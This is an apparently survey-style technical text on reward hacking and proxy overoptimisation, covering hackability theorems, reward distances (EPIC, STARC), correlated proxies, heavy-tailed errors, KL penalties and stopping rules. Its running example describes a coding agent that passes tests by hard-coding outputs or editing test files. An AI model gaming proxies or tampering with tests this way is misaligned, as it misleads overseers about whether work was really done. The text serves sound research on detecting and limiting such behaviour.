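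*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) shows that this theorem needs another condition, which is that the policies' visit counts don't all lie on one line. A visit count records how often a policy takes each action in each situation, with later visits counting for less. If the second policy in the table had visit counts halfway between those of the first and the third, its return would be halfway between theirs under any reward, so no reward could produce proxy A. The condition also excludes lists of only two policies, because two points always lie on one line. With two policies, a proxy can only keep their order, reverse it or tie them, which makes it equivalent, hackable or trivial.

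The correction is minor, since few real sets of policies violate the condition. The theorem has little practical use in either form, because the proxy it guarantees may differ from the true reward by a single tie, and constructing that proxy requires knowing the true reward.

The 2026 paper also gives a more general proof, which compares the direction of policy change that raises the true return fastest with the direction that raises the proxy return fastest. If these directions differ at any policy, some small change to that policy raises one return and lowers the other. If they agree throughout even a small region, the two rewards must order all policies identically, because a policy's return is a ratio of two polynomials in its action probabilities.

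Because this proof doesn't depend on where the two returns come from, it also covers errors in a simulator. Even with a perfect reward, a simulator used for training can give one policy a higher return than another when the real environment does the reverse. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* calls such a simulator exploitable and proves that, on any set of policies with an open subset, every simulator is exploitable unless it is trivial or equivalent to reality. The existence theorem for finite lists has no counterpart for simulators. The paper describes a task with three policies in which every possible simulator gives the same order, so that task has no unhackable alternative to the true order.

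The paper then asks how large the reversals can be. Suppose that the reward per step lies between 0 and 1, and that for any action, the simulator and reality differ by at most δ in the probability they give to any set of next states. Let γ be the discount factor, the fraction of its value that a reward keeps for each step of delay. The simulator and reality can't disagree about two policies by more than ε each, in opposite directions, as long as the effective horizon 1/(1 − γ) is no longer than

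H = ½ · [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)]

With ε = 1, the safe horizon is 11 steps when δ = 0.01 and 101 steps when δ = 0.0001. With a simulator a hundred times more accurate, the developer can therefore plan only about nine times further ahead.

### Does the definition condemn every useful proxy?

When an agent can act at random, nearly every proxy that a developer would consider fails the strict test. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, call the requirement "clearly too restrictive", and Skalse and colleagues describe their own definition as "arguably too strict". One reason is that it counts behaviour the agent would never find. For example, a policy that solves climate change has a high true return but may have a low proxy return for washing dishes. This makes the dishwashing reward hackable, even though an agent learning to wash dishes is unlikely to find that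 policy. Training on a hackable proxy also does not always lead to hacking.

The objection is right about comparisons, where the strict test is no more useful than saying that a proxy "can be gamed". The theorem still helps a developer decide whether careful wording is enough. It shows that wording can't guarantee that every improvement in a proxy's score is safe unless the proxy ranks policies in the same order as the true goal, so the developer also has to limit the policies the agent can reach or the strength of the optimisation.

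To compare proxies, Skalse and colleagues suggest counting a reversal only if it lowers the true return by more than some amount, or weighting reversals by how likely the agent is to encounter them. The first is easy to try on the three policies. The table adds a proxy C and gives each proxy's worst loss. This is the largest fall in true return from any switch between policies that doesn't lower the proxy return, as a share of the gap between the best and worst true returns.

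| | Returns of the three policies | Hackable without mixing? | Hackable with mixing? | Worst loss with mixing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy A | 0, 1, 1 | No | Yes | 50% |
| Proxy B | 0, 2, 1 | Yes | Yes | 75% |
| Proxy C | 0, 1.1, 2 | No | Yes | 5% |

Proxy C orders the three policies correctly but slightly overrates the second. A mixture of 55% of the third policy and 45% of the first has a return of 1.1 under both the proxy and the true reward. Switching from this mixture to the second policy leaves the proxy return unchanged but lowers the true return to 1. Most developers would accept this loss of 0.1 out of a possible 2. Under proxy B, the worst switch is from the third policy to an even mixture of the other two, which keeps the proxy return at 1 but lowers the true return from 2 to 0.5.

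### Measuring the distance between two rewards

Nobody can search all the policies of a realistic agent for the worst switch, so reward distances are meant to predict the loss from the two reward functions alone. Subtracting one function from the other doesn't work, because rescaling a reward can move it far from the original without changing how it orders policies, and two rewards close to zero can be nearly identical even if they order policies in opposite ways.

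Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, introduced a distance called EPIC, for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison, that ignores differences of this harmless kind. One of them is scale. Another is potential shaping, which gives every state s a number Φ(s) and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. A robot might gain points for each metre it moves towards its charger and lose them for each metre it moves away. Over a long run the additions cancel, except for a term that depends only on where the run began, so shaping can't change which policy is best. EPIC is calculated in three steps:

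1. Replace each reward R(s, a, s′), for taking action a in state s and arriving in s′, with R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]. The capital letters are states and actions drawn at random, and E is the average over the draws. Any two rewards that differ only by shaping become identical.
2. Choose a coverage distribution, which is a collection of transitions on which to compare the rewards, and compute the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards across it.
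3. Report √((1 − ρ)/2), which runs from 0 for a perfect match to 1 for exact opposites.

A one-off choice among three policies has no shaping to remove, so the distance depends only on the correlation. With equal weight on the three policies, the distances from the true reward are 0.26 for proxy A, 0.50 for proxy B and 0.03 for proxy C. These distances rank the proxies in the same order as their worst losses.

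Gleave and colleagues prove a bound on regret, the true return lost by following a given policy instead of the best one. If an agent follows the best policy for the proxy, its regret is at most

16 · K · ‖R‖ · D / (1 − γ)

D is the EPIC distance, ‖R‖ is the typical size of the true reward, and K is large enough that the best policies for the proxy and the true reward each make any transition at most K times as often as it occurs in the coverage distribution. The regret goes to zero as the distance does, even in an environment the developer hasn't seen, but the bound is loose. With K = 10 and γ = 0.99, a distance of 0.01 allows a regret of 160 times the typical reward, while a policy that earned the typical reward at every step would collect only 100 times the typical reward in total.

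*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) shows a deeper problem with the bound, which scales with the size of the reward instead of the difference in reward between the best and worst policies. If every policy earns between 1,000 and 1,002, a loss of 2 is the worst possible result but looks negligible next to the rewards. The paper also shows that EPIC can give a positive distance to two rewards that order policies identically in every environment.

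STARC metrics, short for Standardised Reward Comparison, are a family of distances proposed as an alternative to EPIC. Like EPIC, they remove differences in shaping and scale. They also remove differences in how a reward is spread over the possible results of an action, which EPIC keeps. For a fair coin flip, a reward of 2 for heads and 0 for tails gives every policy the same average return as a reward of 1 for either, so the STARC distance between the two rewards is zero. Unlike EPIC, STARC metrics require the developer to know the environment's probabilities or be able to sample from them.

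For each environment, there are constants L and U such that the worst loss, as a share of the available range, lies between L·d and U·d, where d is the STARC distance between the two rewards. The distance is zero exactly when both rewards rank all policies in the same order. Gleave and colleagues point out that no distance can have a lower bound that holds in every environment, because in some environments actions make no difference and regret is always zero. STARC metrics have a lower bound because each is calculated for a particular environment.

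The constants L and U also limit what can be concluded from comparing distances. If proxy P has a distance of 0.10 and proxy Q has a distance of 0.12, Q may still have the smaller worst loss. P is certain to have the smaller worst loss only if U times P's distance is less than L times Q's distance, and a developer will rarely know either constant.

Experiments suggest that the rankings are good but imperfect. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues compared 49,152 pairs of random rewards in small random environments. The correlation between distance and regret was 0.78 for EPIC and 0.86 for a STARC metric that used the same formula for size and distance. They also estimated STARC distances from samples in a simulated robot-arm task. The estimate was 0.90 for a reward and a shaped copy of it, although the true distance was 0. It was 1.71 for the reward and its exact opposite, and two other rewards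 fell between them in the expected order. A developer can therefore use these estimates to rank proxies on one set of samples, but shouldn't rely much on a single value.

EPIC can also exaggerate the difference between two learned proxies. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that EPIC's first step evaluates rewards on transitions outside their training data, where a learned reward's values may be inaccurate. The measured difference can then depend on situations that never occur.

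### Correlation under a reference policy

Laidlaw and colleagues start from the idea that a designer chooses a proxy by picturing ordinary behaviour and picking a number that rises and falls with the goal. For example, in a traffic simulator where a few automated cars travel among human drivers, average speed is a sensible proxy for short commutes, because higher speeds go with shorter commutes when people drive normally.

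Their definition uses a reference policy, such as the agent before training, to represent "ordinary behaviour". A proxy is r-correlated if its correlation with the true reward is r > 0 over the states and actions that the reference policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy has a lower true return than the reference policy. In the traffic simulator, the optimised cars blocked the motorway's on-ramps. Traffic on the motorway sped up, but the cars stuck on the ramps never arrived.

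In the running example, suppose the true reward is 1 for a proper fix and 0 for anything else, and each complete plan is treated as a single action. Under the reference distribution, the proxy "all tests pass" has a correlation of 0.69 with the true reward. Protecting the test files raises the correlation to 0.74, while banning hard-coded outputs instead raises it to 0.89. The ban is the better single addition by this measure, as it was by the unintended share.

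A high correlation isn't enough by itself, because it can break down as the agent changes. Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower bound on the improvement in true return:

true improvement ≥ (1/r) · [p − √((1 − r²) · χ²)]

Here p is the improvement in proxy return, and both improvements are in standard deviations of the respective reward under the reference policy. The term χ² measures how far the agent's behaviour has moved from the reference policy. It is the ratio of how often the new policy does something to how often the reference policy did it, averaged over everything the new policy does, minus 1.

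If the developer discards every failed attempt, the pass rate rises from 0.08 to 1, each passing plan becomes 12.5 times as common, and χ² is 11.5. The bound then guarantees that the chance of a proper fix rises by at least 0.27. It actually rises by 0.46, from 0.04 to 0.50. If training instead produces an agent that always hard-codes the outputs, the pass rate, and therefore the proxy return, improves by the same amount, but hard-coding becomes 33 times as common and χ² is about 32. The bound is then negative, so it doesn't guarantee any improvement, and the chance of a proper fix in fact falls to zero.

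Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, tightened the bound by working out the worst true reward that is consistent with a given correlation. Their version, in the same units, is

true improvement ≥ r·p − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − p²)

For the developer who discards failed attempts, it gives 0.46, which is exactly right. For the agent that always hard-codes, it is negative too. Liu and colleagues also trained agents to do well under that worst reward, and those agents had better worst-case returns than agents trained with the earlier method.

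Both bounds assume that the new policy does only things that the reference policy also did. If it does anything else, the correlation doesn't limit how low the true reward can be. Suppose an agent has never edited a test file. A proxy that bans hard-coded outputs but leaves the test files writable then has a correlation of 1 with the true reward, and the correlation stays at 1 until the agent edits a test.

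Laidlaw and colleagues tested the definition in five settings, including the traffic simulator, an insulin treatment simulator and language model training on a learned score. Every proxy correlated with the true reward under the reference policy, but optimising any of them without restriction produced a policy worse than the reference. In the traffic simulator, the true return fell from about −2,300 to −57,000. When they added a penalty for moving away from the states and actions that the reference policy visits, the true return rose to about −1,150, close to the −930 they got by training on the true reward.

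The threshold in this definition allows some unintended successes without counting them as reward hacking. The developer who discards failed attempts has not suffered reward hacking, even though half of the successes are unintended, because a 50% chance of a proper fix is much better than 4%. Someone who objects to the unintended means themselves also needs to know what share of successes are unintended.

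### Low error on the data can still mean high regret

Many proxies are learned from examples and are usually judged by their error on examples held back from training. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues explain that this test is not enough, because it measures the proxy's accuracy only on that kind of data, and optimising the proxy changes the data.

A proxy with a small average error can still lead to a very bad result when an agent is trained on it. Suppose a learned score runs from 0 to 1 and is exactly right on 999 of every 1,000 outputs that the current agent produces. The remaining output is worthless but gets the top score, so the average error is only 0.001. An agent trained hard on this score may produce the worthless output every time and so achieve nothing of value.

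Low average error does guarantee low regret if the data cover everything the agent might do. If every possible output makes up at least a fraction p of the data, an average error of e means that the error on any single output is at most e/p, and the regret from picking the output with the highest score is at most 2e/p. With e = 0.001 and p = 0.1, this limit is 0.02. With p = 0.001, it is 2, which guarantees nothing if regret can't exceed 1. The factor K in the EPIC bound reflects the same problem. Language models can produce so many different outputs that p is tiny for any data set.

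For learned scores, developers often report ranking accuracy, the share of comparisons in which the output that judges preferred gets the highest score. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for such scores, finds that accuracy is a good guide for best-of-n sampling. For reinforcement learning, it finds that high accuracy is necessary but not sufficient.

Part of the explanation is that accuracy doesn't measure how far apart the scores are. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that training on even an accurate score is very slow if the score barely varies across the outputs an agent is likely to produce. Their lower bound on training time grows with the inverse cube root of the variance, so a variance a thousand times smaller makes the bound ten times larger. An agent can therefore learn more slowly from a perfectly accurate score than from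 an inaccurate one that separates its outputs well. Since the variance depends on which outputs are likely, the best score for one model may be a poor one for another. In their experiments, training on a proxy sometimes gave better results than training on the true reward.

The kind of error matters too. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, sort a proxy's errors by what they do to training:

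- A harmful error gives a high score to a poor output. It can cause reward hacking, or just slow training down.
- A benign error has almost no effect, for example because the output scores below the agent's current average and so doesn't become more common.
- A beneficial error gives a low score to a mediocre output that the agent would otherwise settle on.

In the running example, a proxy that gives half marks for a partial fix may be closer to what the developer values than one that gives nothing. But the agent produces partial fixes far more often than proper ones, and Shang and colleagues show that rewarding partly correct outputs can hold training back when the agent is much more likely to produce them than fully correct ones. The cruder pass-or-fail proxy may therefore lead to more proper fixes, in which case giving no marks for partial fixes would be a beneficial error.

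They also classify errors on very improbable outputs as benign, which seems to contradict the example of the worthless output with the top score. The two cases differ in how long training lasts. In their theorem, the probability below which an error does no harm shrinks exponentially with training time, so an exploit rare enough to ignore in a short run can matter in a long one.

Shang and colleagues used these categories to build versions of ranking accuracy that give harmful errors more weight. The new versions usually predicted a trained model's performance better than ordinary accuracy did, although the correlation was still weak in some cases.

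### Choosing between two proxies

Which comparison a developer can make depends on how much they know about the true reward.

| Method | What it needs | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| Hackability check | True and proxy returns for a list of policies | Yes or no, and the policies whose order is reversed |
| EPIC | Both reward functions and a coverage distribution | A distance from 0 to 1, with an upper bound on regret |
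| STARC | Both reward functions and samples from the environment | A distance that bounds the worst loss from above and below |
| Correlation | True and proxy rewards on runs of a reference policy | A correlation, and a guaranteed improvement for a given change in behaviour |
| Ranking accuracy | Judges' preferences between outputs | The share of comparisons the proxy gets right |
| Trial training | Time to train an agent on each proxy, and a way to assess the results | The true return, in that environment, of the policies that training finds |

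**The true reward is known.** This is common in simulated environments, and it also happens when the true measure is too slow or expensive to use in training. If the agent can follow only a few fixed policies, the developer should calculate all the returns and look for reversals. Otherwise, a STARC distance is better when the agent will work in one environment that the developer can sample, and EPIC is better when the agent will move between environments.

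**The true reward is known on samples.** For example, engineers may have inspected a few hundred repairs by hand. The developer can calculate how well each proxy correlates with the engineers' verdicts on runs of the current agent, and then limit how far training may move the agent's behavior away from those runs. The sample should also include runs from other sources, such as an agent told to look for exploits. If proxy P correlates better on ordinary runs but proxy Q correlates better on exploit-seeking ones, Q is the safer choice for heavy training.

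When the true reward is known only through judges, the developer can ask them to compare pairs of outputs from the agent that will be trained, since a proxy's accuracy on another model's outputs may not carry over. Cases where a proxy scores a poor output above the agent's average deserve the most attention. For best-of-n sampling, the more accurate proxy is a reasonable choice. Before longer training, a short trial with each proxy is worthwhile, with the judges comparing the results without knowing which proxy produced them.

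The methods can give conflicting results. Gleave and colleagues designed a reward called Mirage to make reward distances misleading. In a simulated maze, Mirage matches the true reward everywhere except near one out-of-the-way spot, where it gives a higher reward than at the real goal. The table compares Mirage with a reward learned by regression and gives the true return of agents trained on each.

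| Reward | EPIC distance on random runs | EPIC distance on random and expert runs mixed | True return after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.00006 | 0.00004 | −5.19 |
| Learned by regression | 0.036 | 0.026 | −5.47 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.397 | −30.4 |

On random runs, Mirage looks about twice as good as the learned reward. After training, it is far worse, because the agent goes to the spot that the random runs hardly ever reached. On expert runs, Mirage's distance is 0.00005, the same as the true reward's distance from itself. Only the mixed runs both get round the wall and stray from the direct route, and on those the distance correctly shows that Mirage is worse than the learned reward.

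Trial training would have exposed Mirage immediately, but it can also be wrong. In another example from Gleave and colleagues, a user prefers state A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks C above B. The trained agent still goes to A, so the trial reveals no problem. If A later becomes unreachable, the agent goes to C, the worst of the three. A reward distance with enough coverage of B and C would have revealed the error. When a distance and a trial disagree, the developer should find the transitions on which the proxy and the true reward differ most, and check whether the agent could reach them in deployment.

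## Finding how far a proxy can be optimised before results get worse

Selecting harder for a proxy often improves results at first and then makes them worse. In the running example, this happens with the graded score that ranks both unintended plans above the proper fix. When the developer keeps the best of n attempts, the result is a proper fix only if no attempt used unintended means and at least one was a proper fix. This has probability 0.96ⁿ − 0.92ⁿ, which rises from 0.04 for one attempt to 0.26 for 17 and then falls, so the developer should stop at 17 attempts.

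That calculation is possible because the example gives the probability of every plan. With a real proxy, the developer has to either predict the turning point from assumptions about the proxy's errors or measure true results at several levels of optimisation pressure.

### Goal plus independent error

The simplest model is M = G + ξ, where M is a plan's proxy score, G is its value under the intended goal and ξ is the error. A high score can come from a high G, a high ξ or some of each. Which is most likely depends on the tails of the distributions of G and ξ, meaning how quickly probability falls as values become more extreme.

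Suppose the goal G and the error ξ are independent and normally distributed, with mean zero and the same variance. By symmetry, each contributes half of any score on average, so the expected goal at score m is m/2. Selecting for a higher score therefore always raises the expected goal, but only by half the increase in score. The table compares this case with one where the error is heavy-tailed and follows Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, a bell curve on which extreme values are much more common. The goal is standard normal in both cases.

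| Proxy score | Expected goal, normal error | Expected goal, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.46 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 0.83 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 0.41 |
| 20 | 10.0 | 0.20 |

With the heavy-tailed error, the expected goal peaks at a score of about 3 and then falls back towards its average of zero. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, a forum post, explains why a normal error behaves differently. A normal variable that is at least 4 standard deviations above its average has less than a 1% chance of being at least 5 above it. Larger values of either component quickly become much rarer, so when both are normal, a score of 10 most probably combines a goal of 5 with an error of 5. A t-distributed error that exceeds 4 also exceeds 5 more than half the time, so a score of 10 is more likely to come from one huge error.

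The variable ξ is heavy-tailed if its tail shrinks more slowly than any exponential, meaning that eᵗˣ·P(ξ > x) grows without limit as x grows, for every positive t. As long as the error is independent of the goal, selecting for high scores can't push the expected value of the goal below where it started.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) examines the correlation between M and G among the top fraction α of plans by proxy score. As selection gets stricter, this correlation goes to zero under the weak form of Goodhart's law, which makes further selection useless, and becomes negative under the strong form, which makes further selection harmful. All the paper's results in the table assume an independent error.

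| Goal | Error | Effect of ever stricter selection |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform from 0 to 1 | Exponential | Weak: the expected goal rises, then stays level |
| Normal | Normal | Very weak: the correlation fades slowly while the expected goal keeps rising |
| Uniform from 0 to 1 | Power law | Strong: the expected goal rises, drops sharply and returns to its average |
| Power law | Power law with a thinner tail | None: the correlation goes to 1 |
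| Power law | Power law with a thicker tail | Strong |
| Uniform from 0 to 1 | Log-normal | Simulations suggest a rise, a fall and a second rise, but there is no proof |

In the first case, if the errors average a tenth of the goal's range, the expected goal levels off at 0.90.

The correlation turns negative in the power-law cases because errors that pass a higher threshold exceed it by more on average. Suppose the density of the error falls as x⁻⁴ and the developer keeps every plan that scores at least 3. A worthless plan needs an error of at least 3 to be kept, and the worthless plans that are kept score 4.5 on average. A plan worth 1 needs an error of only 2, and the plans of this kind that are kept score 4 on average. Among the plans kept, a lower value therefore goes with a higher average score.

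El-Mhamdi and Hoang derive a rule of thumb for such errors. If the overall correlation between proxy and goal is ρ, the fraction selected should be no smaller than √(1/ρ² − 1). With a correlation of 0.9, the developer should keep at least the top 48% of plans, and with 0.99, at least the top 14%. Selecting the top 1% safely requires a correlation of 0.99995. The rule is too strict for many proxies. In the running example, passing tests had a correlation of 0.69 with the proper fix, so the formula gives more than 100%, which rules out any selection. Yet discarding the 92% of attempts that failed raised the chance of a proper fix from 0.04 to 0.50. A pass-or-fail score is bounded, so it can't have the extreme errors for which the rule was derived.

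### When the error depends on the goal

Independence rarely holds in practice. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* argues that more complicated plans are likely to have larger effects and be harder to evaluate, although some very good plans, such as formal proofs, are easy to check. In the running example, the plan completely determines the error, which is why the graded score at the start of this section did so much harm without a heavy tail.

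If the error is not independent of the goal, the expected goal can fall without limit as selection gets stricter. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case where this happens even though the error averages zero and has the same variance at every value of the goal. The worst plans have the heaviest error tails, so they get the most extreme scores.

They also simulated a recommender system whose designers underestimate how strongly past recommendations shape what a user asks for next. Across 100,000 random settings of the algorithm, measured and true satisfaction correlated at 0.8. The setting with the highest measured satisfaction, 61,099, had a true satisfaction of 986, while the best available setting would have reached a true satisfaction of 56,539. This is a toy model, but it shows that a proxy can correlate well with the true objective across ordinary candidates even when the candidate that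 scores highest on the proxy is terrible.

*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* analyses two kinds of dependence. In the first, goal and error are jointly normal, with variances a and b and covariance c. At a high score m, the expected goal is approximately

m · (a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

With a = 1 and b = 0.5, the goal's share of the score is 0.67 if goal and error are independent, 0.62 if c = 0.3 and 0.78 if c = −0.3. Dependence changes how fast the goal rises but doesn't make it fall. The paper calls this outcome benign because the goal keeps rising even though its correlation with the score fades. The result assumes that the goal varies more than the error, so the proxy starts out positively correlated with the goal.

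In the second kind, the goal has an exponential distribution and the error has a power-law tail, with large errors concentrated on plans of little value. Stricter selection then drives the goal to zero, its minimum. Surprisingly, the goal falls faster when the error's tail is thinner, so a developer can't rank proxies by tail thickness alone. The paper calls a case "strong" only if the goal falls to its minimum, and "weak" if it only falls back to its average. El-Mhamdi and Hoang use "strong" more broadly.

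Light-tailed errors don't guarantee that optimising a proxy improves results either. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) describes a proxy that scores very good and very bad outputs exactly but adds random error to the scores of mediocre ones. Suppose quality is standard normal, and outputs within 1 of the average get a normal error with a standard deviation of 2. The highest scores then go almost entirely to mediocre outputs with large positive errors, so expected quality levels off at no more than 1 as the score rises.

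### When a KL penalty fails to help

Developers who train a language model on a learned score usually penalise it for moving away from the starting model. They train it to maximise its expected score minus β times its KL divergence from the starting model, where β sets the strength of the penalty. They hope the score's errors stay small near the starting model. Kwa and colleagues prove that whether this holds depends on the tail of the error distribution, meaning how quickly errors become less likely as they get larger.

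Suppose the starting model's scores have a heavy tail, with probability 1/t³ of exceeding t. A new policy copies the starting model, except that 1% of its outputs score above 1,000. This raises the average score by at least 10 or so, at a KL divergence of about 0.15 nats. If instead one output in 100,000 scores above a million, the average still rises by at least 10 or so, but the divergence is only 0.0003 nats. With a high enough threshold, a policy can reach any average score at almost no divergence. Its true value barely changes, because it behaves like the starting model nearly all the time.

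With a light tail, the same trick requires a large KL divergence. If the probability of a score above t is e⁻ᵗ, raising the average by 10 this way takes roughly 10 nats, even with a very high threshold.

The main theorems cover both penalties and simple selection above a threshold.

| Method | Assumptions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | The score is heavy-tailed under the starting model and has a finite average. The true value is light-tailed. The score depends only on the finished text. | Some policies combine any score, however high, with almost no divergence and no more true value than the starting model |
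| KL penalty | Goal and error are independent and light-tailed. The goal has no upper limit, and the score is continuous. | As the penalty weakens, the best policy's true value grows without limit |
| Threshold | Goal and error are independent. The error meets a slightly stronger condition than being heavy-tailed. The goal has a finite average and a sufficiently thinner tail. | As the threshold rises, the expected goal returns to its average |
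| Threshold | Goal and error are independent. The error's tail is thinner than any exponential. The goal has a finite average and no upper limit. | As the threshold rises, the expected goal grows without limit |

The first result shows that bad policies exist but leaves open whether training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think that under a fixed penalty, the score and the divergence are more likely to grow together, which leaves room for true improvement. They worry more about a cap on the divergence, because once the score is large, an agent under such a cap can gain more by making its rare exploits more extreme than by keeping its ordinary outputs good.

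*Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty* suggests limiting how much more likely any single action may become, which still yields some true improvement when errors are heavy-tailed. Another remedy is to cap the score, but that can create a new mismatch with the true goal. For example, profits from share trading are heavy-tailed, so a capped reward would give an agent no incentive to pursue the largest gains or avoid the largest losses.

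### Estimating a tail from samples

To estimate the tail of a proxy's error, a developer has to find the true values of a sample of outputs, subtract them from the proxy's scores and look at the largest differences. One method fits a generalised Pareto distribution to the amounts by which errors exceed a high threshold. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (2026) explains that the distribution's shape parameter is positive for a heavy tail, zero for an exponential tail and negative for a tail with an upper limit.

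The Hill estimator is simpler. It divides each of the largest errors by the threshold and averages the logarithms of the results. Suppose the threshold is 10 and the three errors above it are 12, 15 and 40. The average logarithm is 0.66, so the estimated probability of an error above x falls as x to the power −1/0.66, or about x⁻¹·⁵. If the largest error had been 20 instead of 40, the estimate would be x⁻²·³. That one change takes the estimated tail from infinite to finite variance. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) notes that a high threshold leaves few observations and a noisy estimate, while a lower one includes ordinary values that provide little information about the tail.

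Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, which developers train to score text. They scored 30,000 random strings with each model, and used the larger one, Starling 7B-alpha, to score 16,000 texts written by a language model. The scores looked roughly normal, except that Starling's scores on random strings were ambiguous. They then searched for strings that Starling would overrate and found one that scored 2.24, compared with 0.33 for ordinary text. But the language model was so unlikely to write this string that using it 1% of the time would have required 13 nats for a gain of about 0.02. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) also notes that widely used reward models often look light-tailed on familiar prompts.

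This is reassuring about those models, but it doesn't settle the question for three reasons. First, the tests measured the tail of the score, which usually but not always matches the tail of the error. Second, they covered a tiny part of what a model can write. Kwa and colleagues put the number of possible texts in their search at more than 10²⁰⁰⁰, and optimisation favours the ones that a sample is likely to miss. Third, even light-tailed errors can do harm if they depend on the goal. Kwa and colleagues suspect that this explains why earlier experiments found overoptimisation in scores that appear to be light-tailed.

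Developers also need to know whether a decline will come within the range of optimisation pressure they will use, because a heavy-tailed error can cause one far beyond it. *Whether or Where?* (2026) simulated best-of-n selection with up to 512 attempts, using a goal with upper and lower limits and several kinds of independent error. Normal errors never caused a decline, while errors from t distributions with between 2.5 and 6 degrees of freedom always did. With 30 degrees of freedom, the theory also predicts an eventual decline, but none appeared. The goal falls back at a rate of n to the power −1/30, so it would take around 10³² attempts to reach the stage that the heaviest-tailed error reached at 512.

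### Measuring the decline in trained agents

A more direct approach is to train agents on a proxy at different levels of optimisation pressure and plot their true return. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues did this in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), using small simulated environments where the true reward was known. They controlled the pressure either by adding a bonus for acting randomly or by making the agent choose better actions only somewhat more often than worse ones. They define the pressure as λ = e⁻ᵅ, where α is the strength of this randomness. The agent acts at random at λ = 0 and follows the best policy for the proxy at λ = 1.

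They rescale the true return so that the worst policy gets 0 and the best gets 1. The normalised drop height is the true return at full pressure minus the highest true return at any pressure. If an agent's true return peaks at 0.8 and is 0.5 at full pressure, the drop height is −0.3. A value of zero means that the true return was highest at full pressure.

Drop height ignores where the peak is and how suddenly the decline comes. Four other metrics in the paper's appendix take more of the curve into account:

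- Simple integration multiplies the area under the curve before the peak by the area after it.
- Weighted correlation–anticorrelation is based on how closely the true return follows the pressure on each side of the peak, and gives more weight to peaks near the middle.
- Regression angle fits a straight line to each side and multiplies the two angles.
- Relative weighted integration uses the gap between this curve and that of an agent trained on the true reward.

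In a separate collection of 40,000 environments, all the metrics were strongly correlated, so Karwowski and colleagues used drop height, the simplest.

The main experiment covered grids with up to 14 squares on a side, grids with a cliff the agent could fall off, environments with up to 512 states and random transitions, and branching trees. In each environment, the researchers drew a true reward and a second reward at random and blended the two in different proportions to make ten proxies. The true return rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 cases.

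That figure depends on the mix of environments and rewards, just as an unintended share depends on the reference distribution. It includes declines of any size and comes from randomly blended proxies. A designer's proxy may go wrong more systematically. All the designed proxies that Laidlaw and colleagues tested did harm under unrestricted optimisation.

### Why the decline starts, and a rule for stopping before it

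Karwowski and colleagues explain the decline geometrically. They treat each policy as a point whose coordinates are its visit counts, and together these points fill a solid with flat sides. Any return rises steadily in one direction through this solid. An agent that improves its proxy return as fast as possible moves in a straight line until it hits a side, then has to turn and follow that side. The true return rises along the first stretch as long as the angle between the true and proxy directions is less than 90°, but it may fall after a turn.

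Suppose, for example, that a coding agent can vary how much it tailors its code to the tests (x, from 0 to 2) and how thoroughly it repairs bugs (y, from 0 to 1). The proxy is x + 2y and the true value is 3y − x. Starting from x = 0 and y = 0, the proxy rises fastest if the agent increases y twice as fast as x, until y reaches its limit of 1 at x = 0.5. By then the true value has risen from 0 to 2.5. After that, the agent can raise the proxy only by tailoring more, and the true value falls to 1 as x increases to 2.

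Results are less likely to get worse when the angle between the proxy and the true reward is small. The risk grows as optimisation continues, because each change of direction takes the agent further from its original one.

This leads to a stopping rule. The developer needs an upper limit θ on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. At each step of training, they divide the gain in proxy return by the distance that the visit counts have moved. They stop at the first step where

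gain / distance < sin θ · (steepest possible gain per unit of distance)

Below that rate, at least one true reward within the angle θ would fall if training continued. In the coding example, the steepest possible gain is √5, or 2.24, and the angle is 45°, so the threshold is 1.58. The agent gains 2.24 per unit on the first stretch and 1 per unit after the turn, so the rule stops it at the peak. If the developer had wrongly believed the angle was at most 20°, the threshold would have been 0.76, and the agent would have continued to the bad end.

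The rule prevented a decline in every experiment, but it often stopped agents that would have kept improving. The table shows the true reward lost by stopping early, averaged over the two training methods.

| Environment | Average loss | Median loss |
|---|---|---|
| Random transitions | 10% | 0.1% |
| Trees | 21% | 9% |
| Grid, random penalties everywhere | 30% | 21% |
| Grid, one path without penalties | 41% | 37% |
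| Grid with a cliff | 44% | 43% |

Stopping early sometimes achieved a higher true reward than continuing. But in four fifths of the runs the true reward never declined, so the stopping rule could only reduce it or make no difference. The losses were smaller when the proxy was close to the true reward. The experiments also used the correct angle, which a developer would have to estimate. If the estimate is too high, the agent stops too soon, and if it is too low, the guarantee no longer holds. Visit counts are also hard to measure in large environments.

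### Overoptimisation curves for language models

The best-known curves for language models come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Since human judgments are expensive, the researchers let one large reward model stand in for the true reward and called it the gold model. They trained smaller proxies on its labels, optimised against the proxies and recorded the gold score. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gain in gold score under best-of-n selection fits

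R(d) = d(α − βd)

and under reinforcement learning it fits d(α − β log d). The constants α and β depend on the method, the size of the proxy and the amount of data.

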